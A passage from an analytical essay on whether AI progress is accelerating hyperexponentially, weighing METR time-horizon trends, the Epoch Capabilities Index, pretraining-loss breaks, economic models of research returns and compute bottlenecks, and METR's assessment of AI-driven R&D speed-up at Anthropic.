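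### Whether computing would fail in the same way

The failure of the 1960 forecast shows that a hyperbola can fit for many centuries, rest on a plausible mechanism and still stop fitting within a decade or two. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's general-audience account of his work, calls this the natural fate of models of early growth. The failure is a good reason to give little weight to a singularity date, but it doesn't show when or how another hyperbolic trend would end.

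Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that output accelerated over the past 10,000 years because labour, capital and technology could all build up together, and that the acceleration stopped because birth rates fell. If AI systems could do the work of people, more output could again fund more workers, since software can be copied. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as turning money into researchers, and suggests that it might restore the trend towards a singularity that ended when population growth fell.

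This reply restores the link only if AI can replace people in nearly all the work that matters, including research. The loop would also have a new weakness, because somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that AI runs on. If returns fell and investors stopped raising their budgets, the number of AI workers could level off long before it reached a physical limit, much as the number of children did.

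## Whether measured AI progress is speeding up

If AI has started to restore the feedback that falling birth rates broke, measured AI progress should be speeding up. Three series are long enough to check this: time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Progress on all three has sped up since 2023. It is much harder to tell whether the pace keeps rising, as hyperexponential growth requires, or switched once to a faster exponential, and the same ambiguity remains in the hardware records.

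### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The study used 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of files. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours and cover programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The other seven are machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. METR timed skilled professionals in more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and then ran 13 AI models released from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks.

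For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that a task takes people:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

More capable models have a higher α, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the t at which p is one half. The left-hand side is zero there, so the horizon equals 2^(α/β).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt gave separate figures for 2024 and 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). METR re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with more long tasks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports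 the results with 95% confidence intervals. The latest figure is from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues.

| Date of estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019–2025 | about 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days |
| August 2025 | 2025 up to August | 135 days |
| January 2026 | 2019–2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) |
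| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

Horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3-fold a year, while those that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the longest horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in less than ten months.

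The doubling times in the table get shorter, as they would under hyperexponential growth. They also fit a single switch, in 2023 or 2024, from doubling about every seven months to doubling about every four, because the 110-day doubling time for November 2026 lies just inside the confidence interval of the January estimate for the period since 2023.

An average doubling time also can't show whether doublings got shorter within the period it covers. Suppose the doubling time was 4.5 months in March 2025 and each doubling since then took 10% less time than the one before, as in Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential case. By November 2026 the doubling time would have fallen to about 2.5 months, and the curve would become infinite roughly two years later. Yet the average over those 20 months would be 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure. A forecaster would have to compare the start of the period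 with its end to tell this curve from a steady exponential.

The measurements are least reliable at the end of the period. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warned early in the year that models had nearly saturated even the expanded set of tasks. As the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the set contains few very long tasks, and METR more often had to guess how long people would need for them. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The horizon reached 27 hours by November. If 12 hours was right for February, the doubling time was nearly eight months. If 5.3 was right, it was less than four months, and if 66 was right, horizons fell. The change of tasks in November makes the comparison even less reliable.

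A single result can quickly change a forecaster's mind. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the 20 hours or less that the long-run trend implied. Less than two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, though it comes from harder tasks.

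Errors in the human times affect the estimated doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible case, in which METR's harder tasks attracted stronger professionals. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short for a typical professional, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

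A few analysts have seen a slowdown in the same data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models up to November 2025 and put its turning point at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, and horizons were then no more than about two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of around four hours. Opus 4.6 passed that in the month the paper came out. The mistake came partly from minimising the squared error in the horizon itself instead of its logarithm. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon therefore counted 3,600 times as much as a 10% error on a two-minute horizon, and the last few models determined most of the curve. Ge and colleagues did say that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make their own forecast.

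### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Like METR's method, it uses item-response theory, statistical techniques from educational testing that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. METR expresses ability in human working time, while Epoch AI uses points that have no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this makes it possible to merge very different kinds of benchmarks.

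Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the record held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by five points. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it. Fable 5.2's five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier pace, which is a large step for one release. The increase over a longer period is closer to that pace. The record has risen by about 16 points a year since April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 149.

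The clearer change came in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the slope of the leading ECI score roughly doubled in the middle or second half of that year, with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The slope was roughly constant before and after the change.

Looking at each company separately makes a single change in the rate of progress seem more likely. According to nostalgebraist, only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. In both cases the rate roughly doubled, and scores followed nearly straight lines before and after the change. Many people have attributed Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.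 nostalgebraist suspects that both companies began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train reasoning, about a year apart, and that this caused both speed-ups. If AI research assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of this one, the leading score should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't.

The later trend for Anthropic's models is based on about a year of sparse, noisy data, so other interpretations are possible. For example, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph of these models as a sudden jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one.

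Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, around the time that reasoning models appeared. It found none in WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, but that benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most changes in slope. The three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

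### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures a model after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. At each point in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, then averages the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

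In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At these rates, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. The fitted lines also show a larger total fall in loss in the nine months after the break than in more than three years before it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish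 news article on METR's analysis.

This is by far the sharpest acceleration in the three series. However, a two-line fit allows only one change in slope, and nine months of models is too little data to show whether the new trend is curving.

One explanation of the break is that AI has begun to speed up research on pretraining. If so, the break could be the start of the feedback described in models of hyperexponential growth, and loss should fall faster as AI improves. The timing fits, since AI agents had recently become much more useful to researchers. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). That would be after the break, which suggests that AI was not the main cause of the break, although it may have helped.

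The rival explanation is a one-off catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then used the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime for a few larger runs in quick succession. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months apart, which left time for a larger run, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out of their report.

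The losses of individual models support gw's account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026. Part of the steep fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main models to the level GPT-4.5 had already reached.

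Anthropic's record also points towards a catch-up by OpenAI. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in December (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies tested their models on different texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Still, if AI-driven research fully explained the speed-up, it would be odd for it to be so much sharper at OpenAI, which had fallen behind on pretraining.

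The two explanations predict different rates of progress. OpenAI's loss has fallen by an average of a little under 0.05 a year since GPT-3.5. If the company was catching up, the fall should slow to closer to that pace once the backlog is used up. If AI is driving the research, the loss should keep falling at 0.156 a year or faster. Another test would be to plot loss against the computation used in training instead of the date, as Raschka would like to see. If the models from before and after February 2026 lay on one curve, larger training runs would explain the break. If the newer models lay below the curve, better algorithms or data would have contributed, though the chart couldn't show whether people or AI had found them.

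The measurement may also account for part of the break. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but he reports that Toby Ord worries about this and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model has an 11% higher loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the early trend look too flat. It couldn't have produced the steep fall after February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

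### Why loss broke its trend and the other measures did not

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changed slope in early 2026. A break in the loss trend should appear in capability scores too, because better prediction should make models more capable.

Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more of it, for instance by reasoning at length before answering. Both indices let models use as much output as they need, so a model can score higher by making better use of long outputs, even if its loss has hardly changed. The researchers offer this only as a possibility, and METR says such notes receive less review than its reports.

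There is good evidence that loss does not capture everything that makes models capable. Lorica cites GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. That gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise notes that large-scale reinforcement learning in general raised capabilities a great deal but left loss almost unchanged.

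If the METR researchers are right, OpenAI's progress up to early 2026 came mostly from better use of long outputs, and better base models have contributed more since then. But the indices rose in a nearly straight line through this change. Either the gains from long outputs slowed around then, or the improvement in loss has so far added little to benchmark scores. Both possibilities are reasons not to interpret the break in loss as a sevenfold acceleration of AI progress.

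Ge and colleagues had similarly described progress as the product of base ability and reasoning ability, each following its own S-curve. Their fit put the turning point for base ability in November 2024, which is consistent with the flat loss up to GPT-5.2 but not with the steep fall afterwards. The general idea has held up better than the dates. The product of the S-curves can look like a steady exponential, but only as long as new curves keep starting as old ones flatten. It can also look hyperexponential for a while if two steep stretches coincide.

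### The choice of scale

As with chess ratings, a linear rise in the ECI can correspond to exponential growth on another scale, such as time horizons. The leading ECI score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, while time horizons have doubled a little more than three times a year, so each doubling corresponds to roughly four points.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measuring whether AI progress is speeding up requires a unit of capability that is always the same size, and that no measure has one. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody can show that one point on a benchmark, or one doubling of a time horizon, is always the same increase in capability. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, and claims about acceleration depend on comparing the sizes of improvements. For an ability such as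 making scientific breakthroughs, the step from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally might matter more than all later improvement.

Lewis's argument is strongest against statements about capability in general. Someone who wants to know when AI will complete month-long programming projects can use time horizons without a natural unit of intelligence, because the question is about task length. A forecaster runs into Lewis's objection when treating a change in the growth of time horizons as a change in the pace of AI progress as a whole.

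Time horizons are especially prone to this because they can become infinite, like the running time between failures in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose an AI makes fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, and developers reduce this rate by the same amount every six months.

| Months elapsed | Fatal errors per 100 hours | 50% time horizon (hours) |
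|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 5 | 13.9 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 27.7 |
| 24 | 0 | infinite |

If the error rate falls in a straight line and the first doubling of the horizon takes a year, the second takes six months, so the horizon grows hyperbolically. It becomes infinite when the error rate reaches zero, which means only that the AI has become perfectly reliable on this kind of task. If a real model's error rate were constant throughout a task, its horizon for 80% success would be about a third of its horizon for 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was about a fifth, presumably because some tasks are too hard for a model whatever their length.

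Pretraining loss has a similar problem. A standard scaling law says that loss approaches a floor, set by how unpredictable the text really is, as effective compute grows:

L = E + kC^(−a)

Here L is the loss, E is the floor, C is effective compute, and k and a are positive constants. If C grows exponentially, L falls more and more slowly, which is why Cotra and Denain note that scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. If L instead falls in a straight line that would meet the floor at time T, then L − E is proportional to T − t, and C is proportional to (T − t)^(−1/a). This is hyperbolic growth with a returns exponent of 1 + a, and effective compute becomes infinite at T. Each of METR's two straight lines, including the slow one before 2026, therefore implies a finite-time singularity in effective compute if extended far enough. In practice the line has to bend before it reaches the floor.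 The formula also implies that the growth rate of effective compute rose about sevenfold at the break, whatever the values of E, k and a.

The scale of time horizons is uneven as well. METR's basic equation assumes that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount each time a task's length, measured by how long it takes a human, doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how difficulty rises with length from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version was better than METR's at predicting success on tasks not used to fit it, on all 12 scores they used.

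This doesn't explain away the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's published horizons on their logarithmic scale. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length, and a bend in the chart is also a bend in estimated ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

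Their result is more worrying for the future of the method. To measure stronger models, METR has to keep adding longer tasks, and nobody knows how difficulty rises with length beyond about 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly there, measured time horizons will increase sharply without any faster improvement in AI, while a steep rise will lengthen doubling times even if AI keeps improving at the same rate.

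### What the tasks leave out

METR's original tasks, unlike most office work, are self-contained, need little background knowledge, and have answers that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a small set of METR's own programming jobs. METR's horizons are based on the time outsiders take. If the same ratio held in general, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of work by someone who knows the project. This would lower the level of the trend but not change its doubling time, as long as the ratio stays the same for longer tasks.

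"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" rated tasks for messiness, which includes limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Progress on the messier tasks showed no sign of a plateau, so the trend up to 2025 was probably not confined to the least messy tasks.

Tasks that require judgement are harder to place on the chart. METR added some in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually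 match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, but no record is long enough to show whether that improvement has sped up. AI research needs both kinds of work, since somebody has to choose which experiments are worth running before an AI can code them.

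## How strongly AI speeds up its own development

Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to find. Whether AI progress becomes hyperexponential depends largely on which of these effects is stronger. Economists had a model for comparing them long before AI could do research, and most of the recent estimates use it.

### Researchers, duplicated work and harder ideas

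The number of American scientists and engineers doing research rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, yet productivity didn't grow any faster. The economist Charles Jones proposed an explanation in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). His central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λA^(−β), which falls as A rises if the number of researchers is fixed. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate.

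Steady exponential growth therefore needs a growing workforce, and the growth rate of A is then λ/β times that of L. On this account, the extra American researchers only kept growth from slowing down.

Now suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and that they do all of it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing capacity that runs the AI researchers. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many of them on the same chips, so L = CA. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows, putting this into Jones's equation gives

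dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the power law with a returns exponent of r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperexponential only if λ exceeds β, meaning the labour gained from each improvement outweighs the added difficulty of the next. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer.

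In this model, AI gets cheaper to run but no more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, but this is true only if nothing else holds research back.

### The returns ratio

Many papers on AI, including Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), use the letter r for λ/β instead, as does GovAI. A clearer name for λ/β is the returns ratio. It has the same threshold as the returns exponent, because λ/β is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Away from the threshold, the two numbers can be quite different.

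The next table converts one into the other. It also shows how long the growth rate would take to rise tenfold if software efficiency initially tripled every year and AI did all the research.

| λ | β | Returns ratio (λ/β) | Returns exponent (r) | Growth is ten times as fast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 1.47 | 1.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 1.24 | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 4.9 years |
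| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 9.8 years |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.75 | never |

Researchers usually estimate the ratio of λ to β because it is easier to get from historical data. If software efficiency has tripled every year while research effort doubled, the ratio is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. These growth rates don't reveal λ and β separately, so they can indicate whether fully automated research would accelerate, but how quickly it would accelerate is much less certain.

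*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a returns ratio of 1.25 from earlier research and assumes that λ is 0.4, which makes β 0.32. The returns exponent is then only 1.08, so each doubling takes about 5% less time than the one before. The model's uncertainty range for β spans roughly a factor of ten, which is wide enough to include values on both sides of the threshold.

### Estimates from past software progress

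Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared improvements in several kinds of software with rough measures of the effort that went into them. They estimated a returns ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Automated progress would gradually slow if AI research is like chess programming and accelerate if it is like computer vision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers these results suggestive but inconclusive, and recommends preparing for hyperbolic growth in software anyway.

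Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, started from the same evidence and adjusted it. Efficiency data miss some of what researchers achieve, such as new abilities, so the true returns could be higher. But computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and some of the gains came from the extra chips. They judged that the ratio is probably above 1.

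Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the returns, with a median of 1.2. In their model, AI has about a 60% chance of making more than three years of progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of making more than ten. Most of the range is above the threshold, but a long explosion is still fairly unlikely because the model assumes that returns fall as software approaches its limits.

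More recent work by Ho and Whitfill, which GovAI cites, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. GovAI calculates that if the ratio stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Even the most favourable row in the table above shows a slightly longer time, so GovAI probably assumes a faster starting pace.

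All of these estimates describe research that people did. They also depend on counting research effort correctly, and a company's effort includes experiments and engineering that outsiders rarely see. GovAI suggests that companies report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would improve the estimates.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. If a company gets ten times as much research labour but no more computing power, many of the new ideas may have to wait. Economists describe such situations with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. For labour L and experimental computing power K, with equal weights, a standard formula is

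F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is the total research effort, and all three quantities start at 1. The table shows the effect of adding labour while K stays fixed. The rows for σ = 0 and σ = 1 are limits of the formula.

| σ | F with 10 times the labour | F with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
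| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips eventually stops the acceleration, however many AI researchers there are. But a value like 0.8 would be hard to tell from 1 early on, because the first tenfold increase in labour has almost the same effect in both cases.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted this kind of model to data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main version, σ was well above 1, so AI labour could largely replace extra computing power. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, σ was close to zero, so AI labour could replace very little of it. The conclusion therefore depends on whether small experiments are informative about large models.

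GovAI considers this question open. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do it.

Even σ = 1 makes the condition for hyperexponential growth stricter. With equal weights on labour and computing power, doubling labour alone raises total effort by only half a doubling. So if an estimated returns ratio describes researchers and computing power growing together, as they did in the past, it would have to be above 2 for AI labour alone to cause acceleration. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high. More efficient algorithms could make up the difference by letting the same chips run more experiments, but only if those experiments can stay small.

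Hard-to-automate tasks and a shortage of data could cause similar problems. GovAI reports that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, but in fields such as biology they may have to wait for slow real-world experiments. GovAI says there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will matter.

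### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion need strong evidence, because their view requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people, and sustained hyperbolic growth is rare. He finds the existing arguments too weak. He also gives reasons to expect that growth won't keep accelerating: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical limits apply, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

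One of his examples comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which reports that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but not that it exceeds λ, which a slowdown would require. Research effort doubled a little over four times in that period, while density doubled about 21 times, so the returns ratio was around 5. If better chips had supplied all the extra research labour, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

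Thorstad's point depends on the scale used to measure performance, as with chess ratings, and nobody knows which scale is right for AI research ability.

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. A high returns ratio in one decade doesn't show that the ratio will stay high over the next thousandfold improvement, and the studies of computing power don't rule out that one scarce input will stop the process. Proponents can reply that they don't need endless growth. Davidson and Houlden's model includes a ceiling and falling returns, and it still often gives several years of progress in one year. But Thorstad's objection applies more strongly to predictions of longer and larger explosions.

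### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November after METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

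The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

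The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that released models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased models made that interpretation much less plausible and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

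METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training computation isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. That fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's speed-up began with large-scale reinforcement learning. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

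Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public has some evidence that progress sped up, but must rely mainly on METR's judgement about the cause.

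Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

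The 80% figure has a serious challenger. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. This is separate from the computation used to train models, which METR had considered. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

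(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

AI would have to multiply labour by 3.5 to double the speed of software progress through labour alone. If research computing power grew by the same factor as labour, both would only have to double. Doubling labour would by itself make progress 1.46 times as fast, so it would account for a little under half of the increase. Tadepalli's own estimate of labour's share is also below 50%.

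This matters for hyperexponential growth because feedback through software can speed up on its own, at least for a while, but a company can't keep multiplying its research computing power without ever larger budgets for chips.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra uses a three-step calculation to argue that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

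Researchers mainly improve software efficiency, which is one of the two factors in effective compute. If training computation keeps growing at its usual rate, software progress has to more than double for overall progress to double. If software contributes half of the usual growth, it has to advance three times as fast as usual, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If it contributes two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

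Software progress in turn depends on both research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, which corresponds to σ = 1 in the formula for substitution. The rate of progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up easy discoveries faster, so AI has to contribute more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary gain reaches about tenfold after several months. She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain by hiring more people, however many.

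Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra calls surprisingly close to her tenfold figure. The agreement isn't strong support, because the tenfold figure is a requirement of the model that nobody has measured, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial run for METR, found that developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The AI tools of 2026 are far better, so the result no longer describes their usefulness, but it is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

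Tadepalli's argument would also reduce the figure considerably. If research computing power grew in proportion to labour, the second step wouldn't need squaring, and 2 to 3 times the labour would be enough before allowing for harder ideas.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw from all this. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, for which he sees strong evidence. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips, for which he sees only moderate evidence. He divides the feedback into three links:

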